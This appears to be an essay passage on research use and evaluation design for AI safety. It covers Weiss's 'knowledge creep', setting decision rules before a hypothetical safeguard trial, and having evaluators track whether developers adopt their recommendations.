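In the 1970s Carol Weiss and her colleagues interviewed officials in American mental health agencies and found that a study's results seldom settled a decision directly. Ideas from research gradually changed how officials thought about a problem, and the officials often did not remember the source. Weiss called this "knowledge creep". She also found that many decisions had no clear moment when a study could have influenced them, because they built up from small steps by different people.

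The slow route has some value for AI safety, since evidence from 2026 may influence how people design safeguards in 2030, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous release next month. A release has a date and somebody has to approve it, so a test result can influence it directly if the company has decided beforehand what each result will mean for the release.

Suppose the company runs the trial of its emergency-flag safeguard with 186 emergencies in each group, and the rate of missed care is 13.6 percentage points lower with the safeguard, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 23 points. A manager who wants to launch everywhere will point to the 13.6, and one who doesn't want to pay for more nurses will point to the 4. If they had agreed before the trial to launch only if the whole interval was at least 5 points, the result would have narrowly failed, and the company would have collected more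 data before launching. Neither manager would have known at that stage whom the rule would favour, so both would have had reason to choose a sensible one.

A fixed rule creates the pressure that Campbell described, because everyone knows which number matters, and it may not suit circumstances that nobody foresaw. The company could allow managers to override the rule if they publish their reasons. The company also needs to be able to act on a bad result. According to the essay for METR, safeguards can take months to build, so a company that starts building them only after a trial finds a danger will start too late.

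Evaluators should also check what became of their own advice. One policy project told its funder that it had made 20 recommendations, but not how many had been implemented. When the funder's adviser pressed for more, the project replied that only a fifth had been, even partially. Four out of 20 may be a good result if the four were important and the government wouldn't have adopted them anyway, but nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as success. Charnock and colleagues want AI developers to publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and then report on their progress. Before the developer replies, the evaluator could estimate how likely the developer is to adopt each recommendation. Comparing these estimates with the developer's later reports would show whether the evaluator had overestimated its influence.
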